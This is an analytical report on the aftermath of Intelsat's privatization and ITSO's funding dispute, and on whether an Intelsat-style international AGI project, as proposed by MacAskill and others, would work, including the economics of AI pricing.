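In April 2024, SES agreed to buy Intelsat for $3.1 billion (*SES/Intelsat Deal Sees Suggestions of C-Band Conditions*, Communications Daily, 2024). SES's announcement valued the business at $5.0 billion including debt, less than a third of its value in the 2008 buyout. SES had already bought New Skies in 2006, so the deal reunited Intelsat with the company its members had split off in 1998. The ORBIT Act's ban on a merger between Intelsat and New Skies had expired in 2012.

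### Inmarsat's owners

Apax and Permira, two of the four firms that later bought Intelsat, took over Inmarsat in December 2003 in a deal worth about $1.5 billion. Inmarsat argued to the FCC that it had satisfied the ORBIT Act because outsiders now owned most of the company and it had sold bonds to the public. It listed its shares in London in June 2005.

In December 2019 Apax returned with another private equity firm, Warburg Pincus, and two Canadian pension funds. They paid about $3.4 billion for the shares and took Inmarsat off the stock market. Viasat agreed to buy the company from them in November 2021 and completed the purchase in May 2023. The price was about $7.3 billion, including $3.4 billion of debt that Viasat took over.

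### Did privatization open the market?

In 2004 GAO reviewed whether satellite companies could sell their services abroad more easily than before the ORBIT Act. It interviewed government officials, five satellite companies and six experts (scholars and lawyers). All five companies and four of the experts said that access to foreign markets had improved over the previous decade.

Few of them gave the Act any credit. Most pointed to the World Trade Organization's telecommunications agreements and the sale of state telephone companies around the world, and several said access was already improving when the Act passed. One company, however, argued that telephone companies became more willing to buy from Intelsat's competitors once the Act had broken their ownership link with Intelsat.

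That link was still largely intact when GAO did its work. Former Signatories had owned 86.1 per cent of Intelsat at privatization and still owned 76.6 per cent in May 2004. Even without the shares of COMSAT, whose new parent, Lockheed Martin, had never been a Signatory, they owned 54.8 per cent. Any effect that ending their ownership might have on what they bought had therefore barely begun.

The companies still complained that some governments favoured domestic satellites, controlled what could be broadcast or were slow to issue licences. Some thought that telephone companies stayed with Intelsat out of habit, or because they already had the equipment for its satellites. The FCC said the complaints it received were too vague to act on, and the US trade office had received none. GAO's evidence is mostly opinions from companies with a stake in the answer. It suggests that markets opened, but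 it cannot show how much customers saved.

Easier access to foreign markets did not prevent satellite companies from merging. By 2024 SES and Intelsat each had just under half of the US market for delivering television programmes by satellite, according to comments that their competitor Eutelsat filed with the FCC. The FCC approved their merger anyway in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). RCR Wireless' *FCC approves SES-Intelsat merger* attributes the decision to competition from fibre cables and low-orbit satellite networks such as SpaceX's Starlink.

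### ITSO's three duties

ITSO has 149 member governments and a very small staff. ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists three principles that the company must observe:

- It must maintain global coverage and connections between all regions.
- It must serve its "lifeline" customers in the poorer countries that depended on Intelsat.
- It must give all customers access without discrimination.

The lifeline duty was the most specific of these because it rested on contracts with named customers. Intelsat told the FCC that the last of these contracts expired in 2019. The principle still appears in the treaty and in ITSO's reports, but ITSO has proposed deleting the clauses on handling disputes over the contracts. The duties of coverage and equal access remain, and a large satellite operator has commercial reasons to provide much of both.

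ITSO checks compliance by reading Intelsat's reports. In 2006 Intelsat agreed to report on its network plans, customers, revenue and quality of service. It later stopped supplying some of this information, and ITSO concluded that it could not assess whether Intelsat had fully met its obligations in 2025. Intelsat had told the FCC in 2021 that it had never broken the principles in 20 years. It may well have been right, but ITSO no longer had the data to confirm it.

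### The Common Heritage

ITSO's other task is to protect the orbital positions and frequencies that Intelsat registered before privatization, which the treaty calls the Parties' Common Heritage. The members had let Intelsat's claims to these positions take priority over claims for their national satellites. The United States now holds most of the registrations at the International Telecommunication Union, and the United Kingdom holds the rest. These two governments, called notifying administrations, license the positions to the company.

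A government can lose an orbital position if nobody uses it. A government that suspends a registration has three years to bring the frequencies back into use before the International Telecommunication Union deletes the entry. Any other country can then apply for the same position, without any obligation to ITSO's members.

ITSO's *Report of the Director General on the Amended Article XII (c)(ii)* (2018) records the loss of frequencies at two orbital positions over the Pacific. ITSO learned in 2015 that the frequencies at 178 degrees east had been lost. On 12 January 2017, the United States asked for those at 177 degrees east to be deleted. Intelsat kept a third position, at 157 degrees east, only through temporary arrangements with other satellite operators.

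A treaty amendment meant to prevent such losses took effect four days after the American request. The members had approved it in March 2007, but two thirds of them also had to accept it at home, and that threshold was reached only in October 2016, when Nepal and Sri Lanka accepted. The amendment applies if the company gives up a position, uses it in ways the treaty does not allow, or declares bankruptcy. The notifying administration may then license the position only to an operator that has signed a public services agreement with ITSO.

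Intelsat went bankrupt three years later, but it did not have to give up its orbital positions because it had already signed such an agreement and did not cancel it. A position that no company wants is a harder case, because the amendment restricts who may use it but cannot make anyone pay for a satellite there.

In 2025 a working group of members discussed what to do if the United States or Britain could find no operator for a position. ITSO's *AP-41 Working Group 5th Report* (2025) describes a proposal for another member government to register the frequencies and keep them for ITSO's purposes. The plan would depend on that government's goodwill, and its application would wait behind earlier ones at the International Telecommunication Union. Maury Mechanick, the former chairman of Intelsat's Board who is now ITSO's legal adviser, admitted that the scenario was highly speculative.

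The American delegate, Douglas May, objected that ITSO's mission was to make sure companies provided service. He thought the proposal had more to do with governments using ITSO to control unused spectrum. Some members also wanted to transfer existing registrations to additional notifying administrations, one for each region. Mechanick advised that this would require another treaty amendment, and the previous one had taken almost ten years.

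### The dispute over ITSO's budget

A fund set up at privatization paid for ITSO until 2012. After that, Intelsat had to pay an amount negotiated between its chief executive and ITSO's Director General. The public services agreement required them to negotiate in good faith, based on what ITSO had spent in its first 12 years. This arrangement worked for six years. ITSO's yearly income grew from $1.3 million in 2001 to about $1.8 million in 2019, according to its Director General's report on the funding agreement, *Informe de la Directora General sobre el Convenio de Financiamiento* (2026).

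Intelsat stopped funding ITSO in July 2019. ITSO covered its expenses from savings and applied for arbitration that November. Advanced Television's *Intelsat upsets ITSO with non-payment* reports that in March 2020 the arbitrators ordered Intelsat to pay $101,000. Two months later Intelsat filed for bankruptcy, which suspended the arbitration before a final ruling.

That June, Intelsat argued in a bankruptcy court filing that ITSO had a narrow supervisory role and had padded its budget, according to Advanced Television's *Intelsat rejects ITSO claim* (2020). ITSO wanted $1 million for staff whom Intelsat considered unnecessary, including a lawyer and a technical director, and another $200,000 for outside consultants who would do similar work. It also asked for $144,000 for air travel, $100,000 for bonuses and $24,720 for a car. Intelsat added that ITSO had saved more than $800,000 from earlier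 payments and had spent money on conferences and courses unrelated to its duties.

Some of these complaints were reasonable. The lifeline contracts had just ended, so ITSO had less to supervise, and in the year to June 2025 it managed with under $13,000 for travel and hospitality. But ITSO's budget was tiny compared with Intelsat's yearly revenue of about $2 billion. Intelsat had also approved similar budgets for years, and ITSO's *Contribution from the Director General on ToRs 1, 3 and 5* (2025) states that ITSO never learned why Intelsat changed its position. Even if the travel budget was inflated, that would not justify withholding information about Intelsat's network.

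ITSO asked the US government for help. The FCC had required Intelsat, as a condition of its licences, to remain party to the public services agreement. But in 2022 the FCC refused to enforce the payments, treating the matter as a contract dispute for arbitrators. By then, ITSO had spent its entire arbitration fund, which had started at $500,000, and Intelsat had no clear duty to refill it.

Short-term agreements and about $111,000 in voluntary contributions from member governments kept ITSO open. Its audited accounts show that it received $850,000 from Intelsat in the year to June 2025 and spent just over $1 million (ITSO, 2025). At the end of the year it had $20,626 in cash for its operations, enough for about a week, and $15 in its arbitration fund. It owed $156,699 and had assets of $39,473.

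On 3 July 2025, two weeks before SES took over Intelsat, Intelsat agreed to pay ITSO up to $999,000 for the following year, $356,000 less than the budget ITSO's members had approved. According to ITSO, Intelsat presented this as a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The first monthly payment came late, so ITSO could not pay its staff on time.

Bankruptcy also raised the possibility that Intelsat could cancel the public services agreement, because US law lets a bankrupt company cancel contracts under which both sides still have duties to perform. Intelsat did not do so, but ITSO wants to rule out the possibility for the future. It argues that the agreement carries out a treaty, that ITSO owes the company nothing under it, and that the two sides never bargained over it. Conny Kullman signed it for both sides, for ITSO as the last Director General of the old Intelsat and for the company as its first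 chief executive.

### ITSO under SES

When SES bought Intelsat, it took on the company's public obligations as well as its satellites. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre la adquisición de Intelsat por SES* (2026) cites the FCC's finding that the purchase changed neither the public services agreement nor the related licence conditions. SES paid Intelsat's monthly instalments on time, sometimes early, and on 8 December 2025 it signed a new three-year agreement for $1.2 million a year.

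This amount was about a fifth more than Intelsat had offered for the first of those years, but below the approved budget. It did not allow for inflation, refill the arbitration fund or repay the members' contributions. In 2001 dollars, ITSO's income is about half what it was at privatization.

ITSO wants to supervise the company less and cooperate with it more. It offers itself as an "asset" to the operator, with the backing of 149 governments when it speaks on satellite policy. The change may bring ITSO the money and information it lacked, but it is also risky because ITSO will have to negotiate its next budget with the company it supervises.

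Some of ITSO's other proposals would make it more independent, including a guaranteed minimum budget, financial penalties if the company breaks its obligations, and faster, cheaper arbitration. All of these need the company's consent. ITSO's *Tentative Agenda* (2025) for the autumn 2026 members' assembly lists possible changes to the agreement with SES and a model agreement for other operators. ITSO has extended its office lease to 2035.

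### Why IMSO had an easier time

IMSO at first supervised one operator, Inmarsat, and now supervises three. The International Maritime Organization decides which satellite services ships may rely on for distress calls, and for many years Inmarsat's was the only one. It has since approved Iridium, an American network of low-orbit satellites, and, more recently, BeiDou, a Chinese system. IMSO makes an agreement with each operator, checks its distress service and divides its own costs among them. ITSO, which seems to want the same arrangement, notes that IMSO receives its money in full at the beginning of each year.

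A satellite operator has a good reason to pay IMSO. International safety rules require many ships to carry distress equipment that works with an approved service, so an operator that wants this business has to accept IMSO's supervision. SES does not win any customers by accepting ITSO's supervision. SES needs its American licences, but the FCC has made clear that it will not use them to collect ITSO's budget.

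IMSO's task is also easier to define than ITSO's. IMSO can measure how often a distress service fails and how quickly messages arrive, and the world's shipping authorities need someone to check this. ITSO has to judge whether a company offers global coverage and fair access, and since 2019 it has had no lifeline contracts to check. Fewer people would notice if ITSO stopped work, so it was in a weak position when Intelsat questioned its budget.

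The privatization settlements widened this difference. Inmarsat's, in 1999, set out a yearly payment and gave IMSO a special share, while Intelsat's, in 2001, left ITSO to negotiate after the first 12 years. The terms of ITSO's contract are only part of the explanation, though, because Eutelsat's residual organization also works under a public services agreement from 2001 and has got on well enough with its company to amend it seven times.

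### Privatization, debt and Starlink

Privatization made Intelsat's bankruptcy possible, though not likely, by removing the limits on borrowing and creating shares that private equity firms could buy. Inmarsat was also privatized and went through two buyouts, but it never went bankrupt. The main difference was how much Intelsat's owners chose to borrow.

Demand for Intelsat's services was also shrinking. Telephone and data traffic moved to fibre cables, and television viewers moved from broadcast to streaming. Intelsat's revenue fell by about a fifth between 2012 and 2019. SES faced the same decline but had much less debt and stayed solvent. Even after buying Intelsat, SES owed 3.7 times its yearly earnings, compared with ten times for Intelsat.

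Starlink had little to do with Intelsat's bankruptcy. SpaceX launched the first large batch of Starlink satellites in May 2019 and did not open the service to the public until late 2020, months after Intelsat filed. By then Intelsat had carried its debt for more than a decade. Starlink had much more to do with Intelsat's merger with SES, because by 2025 both companies were losing business to faster networks in low orbit.

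ITSO's troubles began with the privatization terms, which made it depend on negotiations with the company it supervised. Intelsat's debt alone cannot explain the dispute, because the company owed around $15 billion from 2013 to 2019 and still paid ITSO without serious trouble. Its bankruptcy then worsened the dispute by stopping the arbitration.

Fibre and low-orbit satellites have also weakened the case for ITSO, since a country with either depends less on SES for its links abroad. ITSO replies that other satellite operators offer global coverage, but none has promised to keep capacity available for the countries that need it most.

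## What would an AI project modelled on Intelsat look like, and does the comparison hold?

An AI project modelled on Intelsat would be a developer owned jointly by several governments, with the United States holding just over half of the equity. A few allies would share in the major decisions, and companies would build the models under contract. The comparison holds best for the bargaining of 1964, when the United States accepted partners it could have done without. It is weakest on security, because Intelsat's members could share satellites without sharing rockets, while the same AI model can have both civilian and military uses.

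### The case for the precedent

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar made the case for this model in a report that Forethought published in March 2025. Earlier writers had mostly looked to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European physics laboratory. MacAskill and Hadshar offered Intelsat as an additional model because they expected the main uses of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to be commercial. They defined AGI as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. They did not claim that Intelsat was clearly better than the other models, or that governments should build AGI together.

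In MacAskill and Hadshar's view, Intelsat proves that governments can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic importance. Intelsat covered the world within five years, and its Soviet rival stayed small. The United States could have paid for the satellites alone, but it gained from having partners because a system imposed by one country would have won less goodwill and every call needed a ground station at the other end. The weighted voting rules of 1964 kept the Americans in charge while giving their allies some influence, and MacAskill and Hadshar think Washington could accept similar rules for AI.

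Governments also reached the interim agreements only two years after the Communications Satellite Act. MacAskill and Hadshar attribute this speed to the small number of negotiators and the decision to postpone the hardest questions. The US government was in a hurry, partly because new transatlantic cables were due by 1966 and might have weakened the market for satellites. It pressed AT&T to tell its European partners that AT&T preferred satellites wherever either satellites or cables would do. Two years may still be too slow for AI, and an AI treaty would have more to settle if its members also had to stop training advanced models on their own.

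The report's other lesson is that a joint project lets governments steer a technology. MacAskill and Hadshar credit Intelsat with choosing high satellites over AT&T's network, and an AI project could likewise fund useful applications and prohibit dangerous ones. But Intelsat had little to do with the choice of orbit, because COMSAT had ordered Early Bird before Intelsat existed.

MacAskill and Hadshar say they focus on Intelsat's early history and do not consider later developments in detail. This weakens their argument that the model suits American interests. By 1979 the United States had lost its automatic veto and its majority, and COMSAT had lost its job as manager. A negotiator in Washington who knew this might demand better terms. They answer that the United States knowingly gave up later influence in return for control of the early decisions, which mattered most. They accept that the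 United States would have less reason to make that trade if its lead in AI were growing.

### MacAskill's plan

MacAskill proposed an AI project modelled on Intelsat in January 2026, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. The paper is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), whose central idea is that countries other than the United States need influence over only a few decisions. The United States would run the project day to day, which should make it less bureaucratic and easier for the US government to accept.

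The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the chip industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, home of the leading chip maker TSMC, to improve the chance that China will join later. Taiwan and China could both buy shares.

| Holder | Equity (per cent) | Votes |
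|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15 | Yes |
| All countries in good standing | 10 | Unclear |
| Other buyers, in stages | 23 | Only for shares that countries hold |

Members would share profits in proportion to their investment. One or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, would develop the models, but the project would own them. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it would have enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

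MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing received their 10 per cent free, the other owners would cover the whole bill. The United States would pay 52/90 of it, or about $578 billion. The eight other founders would together pay $167 billion, an average of $21 billion each. By comparison, Intelsat's members started in 1973 with a $500 million ceiling on their total capital.

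The draft treaty would also forbid members to train any model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations unless the project approved. A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably kept to the same limit and did not attack members. It could then buy model access and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. Members would exclude all other non-members from AI-related trade. Intelsat had no comparable power, since its members only had to consult one another before setting up a rival system.

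Like Intelsat's 1964 agreement, the first treaty would be temporary. Its members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI arriving or by 2045, whichever came first.

MacAskill adds physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock a model unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

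### Who could outvote whom?

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These decisions include which company builds the models, what limits apply to the models' values and behaviour, when to release a model, which countries are in good standing, and how to amend the treaty.

If every share carried a vote, the United States would have 52 per cent and need another 14.7 points to reach the two thirds required for major decisions. It could get them from its fellow founders only if nearly all of them agreed. But companies and individuals would have no votes. If they bought the whole 23 per cent on offer, only 77 points would count, and the United States would have 67.5 per cent of the votes, enough to make major decisions alone. It would also have enough if they bought only 22 points, because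 52 is exactly two thirds of the remaining 78.

MacAskill does not say whether the 10 per cent for countries in good standing would carry votes. Perhaps it would not, since he lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and many of these countries would not be members.

| Who holds the 23 per cent | Do the reserved shares vote? | Points that count | US share of the votes (per cent) | Points the US still needs for two thirds |
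|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8 | 8.0 |
| Companies and individuals | Yes | 77 | 67.5 | None |
| Companies and individuals | No | 67 | 77.6 | None |

Unsold shares presumably carry no votes either. The project would sell the 23 per cent in stages to pay for successive training runs, so the United States would start with at least 67.5 per cent of the votes, whoever bought the shares later. Its control would be greatest when the project chose its first contractor and wrote the first rules for its models.

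In MacAskill's summary of the plan, two thirds of the founding members must also agree to any major decision. With nine founders, the United States would need at least five partners, and any four of the others could block a decision. But the draft treaty in Forethought's appendix omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, so the United States could amend the treaty by itself once it had 67.5 per cent of them. The draft also leaves out the shutdown switches and the division of the weights.

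The omission may be an oversight, since MacAskill presents the plan as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong. But it would remove the allies' main protection. Intelsat's 1964 rule was safer because important decisions needed 12.5 votes beyond those of the largest member, however many that member had.

Smaller countries would have very little say. A seat on the board would require more than 1 per cent of the investment. The project would divide half of the reserved 10 per cent equally among countries and half by population, so even India, with about 18 per cent of the world's people, would receive only about 0.9 per cent of the equity. MacAskill admits that this is unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to keep one country from making every decision.

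### Why would Washington agree?

MacAskill lists several benefits for the United States. Other countries would share the cost, foreign researchers might be more willing to help with a project that their own countries partly controlled, and American developers would get priority for scarce chips. If these benefits did not persuade the United States, its allies could threaten to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival. The rival would be modelled on Airbus, which European countries set up to compete with Boeing and which now has most of the market for jet airliners.

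MacAskill accepts that many of these threats seem far-fetched today. They would become more believable if governments expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, because countries without AGI might fear losing all their power. He thinks an international project is more likely in that situation. But he thinks American leaders will probably see AI as closer to electricity or the internet, in which case cost-sharing would be a larger part of the appeal.

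The version Forethought posted on the Effective Altruism Forum includes further doubts in its footnotes. The United States might well refuse the shutdown switches, so each founder could instead own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. MacAskill had also become more hesitant about the whole idea. He now thought it more likely that AI's self-improvement would be relatively muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make their systems safe. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work.

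### Bostrom's alternative

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) proposes letting foreign governments, pension funds and individuals buy shares in AI companies, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country. The country where a company was based would regulate it, and there could be one leading company or several. A company could also issue some shares with many more votes than others, and reserve these for its founders or for citizens of countries that accepted common safety rules.

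Bostrom argues that this would be quicker than a treaty because company law already exists. Private investors would supply much of the money, and today's AI companies would prefer it to competing for contracts from an international body. Wealthy and powerful shareholders in many countries would also have a personal reason to resist if Washington tried to seize the company.

His legal argument is that American property rights are more secure than American promises to other governments. Britain and the United States agreed during the Second World War to continue their atomic cooperation afterwards, but Congress ended it with the McMahon Act of 1946. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law. But the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and foreign owners can sue for it.

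Intelsat's history gives this argument some support. In 2000 Congress used access to the American market to dictate terms to an organization that the United States had helped to found. But compensation would not solve the main problem with AGI. A government could seize the company, pay its shareholders and keep the models, and the other countries would lose whatever influence they had.

Bostrom therefore suggests physical protection here too. Data centres could run only while enough countries kept sending them a coded signal. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, any six countries, but no fewer, could shut the centres down by withholding their signals.

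Bostrom also compares how widely different models would spread ownership, using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. Shares in the world's companies score roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans would score 0.96, because it would leave out 95.8 per cent of the world's population. This counts against an American national project, but Bostrom gives no figure for an Intelsat model. He grants that an official project among governments might seem more legitimate. Foreign members might also keep more of their profits, since the United States would normally tax an American company.

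Readers who discussed the paper online objected that its proposal would reward founders and early investors for starting a dangerous race. One reply was that governments could keep the model and tax extreme gains more heavily.

### A single laboratory, or a halt

A laboratory modelled on CERN would put governments in charge of the research itself. Bostrom thinks it would be slow to set up, would need huge public funding, and would struggle to keep secrets with an international staff. CERN can publish its physics, but an AGI laboratory might have to protect its models from theft until they were safe.

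*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a laboratory of this kind with a monopoly on advanced AI, which a worldwide ban would stop everyone else from developing. The laboratory would be one of the most secure sites on Earth, perhaps in Singapore. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones and expand their abilities only after proving them safe. Members would share the benefits equally, rather than in proportion to investment as at Intelsat. Scientific discoveries would probably come before commercial income. The proposal sets aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

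A joint developer would not need a worldwide monopoly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies to carry out the largest training runs. An international agency would provide safeguards and monitoring, and a separate agreement would control advanced chips. Under this division, the body that builds AI would not also inspect it.

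Other researchers think nobody should build the most advanced systems yet. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no one knows how to make AI far smarter than humans follow human values. A joint project would face the same problem as a company would. They propose that the United States and China lead a halt that could last for decades, with a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Inspectors would monitor the chips, and governments would also restrict research that could produce better AI with less computing power.

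Scher and colleagues admit that their plan would give up useful AI and the American lead, and would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist. They do leave room for a joint project later, listing a carefully monitored one among the possible conditions for ending the halt.

In September 2026, Andrea Miotti, one of the three people who proposed MAGIC, similarly urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning (Miotti 2026, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*).

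### Military value and stolen models

MacAskill and Hadshar expect AGI to matter more to armed forces than communications satellites did, because it could help with intelligence, strategy, cyberattacks, drones and weapons research. The United States might refuse to share it, or US export laws might restrict sharing. They reply that the founders could be limited to the Five Eyes countries, with other members getting less access to the technology. AI might also become good enough at monitoring to detect military misuse.

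Intelsat avoided the worst of this problem by leaving out rockets, and armed forces built their own satellites for secret messages. An AI project could not divide its work so neatly, because the skills that make a model useful to an engineering company also make it useful to a weapons designer. The proposed solution also conflicts with MacAskill's later plan. The Five Eyes countries trust one another most, but the plan also needs chip suppliers, and none of the four supplier countries it includes belongs to the Five Eyes.

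Leaks would also do more damage than at Intelsat. A foreign company that learned how to build a better satellite still needed a factory, a rocket and several years, whereas a thief who copied a model's weights would need only enough chips to run the model. MacAskill would therefore share less technology than Intelsat did. He also hopes that countries with a share of the profits would have less reason to steal.

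Dividing the encrypted weights would protect stored copies better than models in use. The project has to load a working model onto chips to answer a customer's question, and half of those chips would be in the United States. The other founders would still need inspectors or secure hardware to know that nobody was making a copy.

### Companies already in the lead

In 1964 governments were already heavily involved in satellites and telephone service, whereas today private companies lead AI development and own almost all of the specialized chips. Forethought concedes that this could make a joint project harder to set up and run, unless governments can hire experts quickly. It expects governments to become more involved as AI grows more expensive, more dangerous and more important to defence.

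More government involvement would not by itself create a joint project. In 1962, Congress had to stop AT&T from carrying out a plan, whereas an AI treaty would have to stop companies that already have products, customers and investors from training their next models. MacAskill proposes offering them contracts for much larger training runs, which might interest a company that was short of money or chips. Bostrom doubts that the leading companies would prefer contract work to running their own projects, and the company that expected to win the race would have the least reason to accept.

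### Chips from allies

The United States depends on its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines that have no substitute yet. MacAskill and Hadshar see this dependence as a reason for Washington to want an agreement. They also expect it to slow the negotiations, because Europe's weak position was one reason the 1964 talks went fast.

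MacAskill and Hadshar note that this advantage would shrink if the United States built its own chip industry or already had enough chips to develop AGI. MacAskill wants the other democracies to form a coalition before they approach Washington, much as the Europeans did, but his proposed founding members do not include Taiwan, which perhaps has the strongest position.

In another way, the United States needed other countries more in 1964 than it does for AI today. A satellite call to another country was possible only if that country allowed a ground station. An American AI company can develop and use its models without a foreign partner, and it needs other governments' permission only to sell in their markets. Those governments could refuse, but their citizens and companies would have to do without the service.

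### Larger stakes

In 2025 MacAskill and Hadshar put the world market for satellite communications at about $23 billion and the AI market at more than $600 billion. AGI could be worth far more, because it could do every kind of paid work. They argue that this should make agreement easier, since even a small share would be very valuable; one per cent of a trillion dollars in profit, for example, would be $10 billion.

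That argument applies to profits but not to power. Two countries can divide money in any proportion, but they cannot both have the strongest military or the final say over the most capable model. Larger stakes also make it more tempting to break the agreement later. Intelsat's members could rely on arbitration and book values because no country could have dominated the others by seizing the satellites. MacAskill's shutdown switches are meant to solve this problem, but he doubts that the United States would accept them.

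### Official proposals in late 2026

World leaders called for coordination on AI at the United Nations in September 2026. Speaking for the campaign group Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026, *Statement*) welcomed their calls but wanted practical solutions. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may surpass human abilities, with limits that could loosen as safety methods improved (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Companies could adopt such limits without giving any government an ownership stake.

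Some European governments are building an AI laboratory, EFAI, to rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. The French president's office announced it on 2 December as a public-private research initiative (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) describes it as a non-profit project of seven countries, with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, total initial funding is more than €1 billion, and work should start in the second quarter of 2027.

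EFAI is closer to the Airbus-style rival in MacAskill's list of threats than to Intelsat, because the United States is not a partner. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that medium-sized countries cannot match American or Chinese AI alone, but can keep some technological independence if they work together. EFAI's budget is about a thousandth of the trillion dollars MacAskill expects a single training run to cost, so it is unlikely to worry Washington soon. Europe lacked the technology to threaten Washington with a rival satellite system in the 1960s, and EFAI would have to produce competitive models before a similar threat over AI had much influence.

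## Could their way of selling service work for access to AI models?

Parts of the way Intelsat and Inmarsat sold service could work for AI models. An AI project could charge every country the same price more easily than Intelsat did, and national bodies could resell model access if customers could also buy from other sellers. The financial rules fit AI less well. Intelsat repaid its members over the years in which a satellite earned money, but an AI model can lose most of its market value within months. The published plans for a joint AI project contain no detailed financial rules, so we can only infer how Intelsat's rules would apply to AI.

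### How fast AI prices fall

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, or standard test, falls about 13-fold each year. They used five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question. The cost of reaching a new level of performance falls fastest at first, by 66 per cent a quarter, and slows to a fall of 32 per cent a quarter two years later.

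List prices have fallen more slowly. AI companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores and found that the price per token for a given level of ability fell about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, though it did not fall from January to July 2026. Zhu could not establish that the cost of a completed task had fallen.

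These estimates differ partly because Roodman and Bye follow whichever model reaches a given score most cheaply, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale. The price of any one model falls only about 7 per cent a year after its release. A customer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model therefore saves far more than one who keeps the same model.

AI revenue can still grow, because customers buy more as prices fall and many want the newest model. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a given level of performance became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the most advanced models became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argued that prices were also falling because investors were covering AI companies' losses. A project that had to cover its costs from charges would have to compete with those subsidized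 prices.

### A data centre on Intelsat's terms

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Suppose three members build one and account for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of its use. Under Intelsat's rules they would pay $19 billion, $11.4 billion and $7.6 billion of the up-front cost.

Suppose also that they set a return of 15 per cent, within the range Intelsat aimed for in the 1990s, and repay the capital in equal parts over ten years, as they might for a satellite. In the first year they need to charge $10.4 billion, made up of $0.9 billion for running costs, $3.8 billion for repayment and $5.7 billion for the return. The amount they need to charge then falls slowly as the members get their capital back.

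Whether customers will keep paying those charges depends on why AI is getting cheaper. Some of the saving comes from better models, which the members can run on the chips they already own. The rest comes from better chips, which only a newer data centre has. Roodman and Bye say the cost of AI is falling six times faster than the cost of computing power. If that is a ratio of growth rates, computing power gets about 35 per cent cheaper each year.

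The table assumes that the data centre is always busy. In the third column, the members keep installing the best available models, so their revenue falls only as fast as the price of computing power. In the last column, they sell the same model throughout.

| Year | Charges needed ($ billion) | Revenue with updated models ($ billion) | Revenue with the same model ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
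| 2 | 9.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 4.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 8.7 | 2.9 | – |
| 5 | 8.1 | 1.9 | – |

If the data centre keeps offering the same model, its revenue falls below its running costs in the second year, when members still have $34.2 billion to recover. If it offers updated models, its revenue covers its running costs for six years. Over those six years, members receive $22.1 billion in repayments and return combined, $15.9 billion less than they put in.

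A ten-year schedule would work if prices stayed level, as Zhu found they did in early 2026, but a few months of stable prices are weak grounds for a ten-year commitment. Old chips may also lose value faster than 35 per cent a year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so newer equipment seems to run agents better than its raw computing power suggests.

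The members could protect themselves by taking their money back sooner. This schedule repays them in five years, with the same 15 per cent return, if revenue falls by 35 per cent a year:

| Year | Revenue needed ($ billion) | Running costs ($ billion) | Return ($ billion) | Repayment ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 15.2 |
| 2 | 14.1 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 9.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
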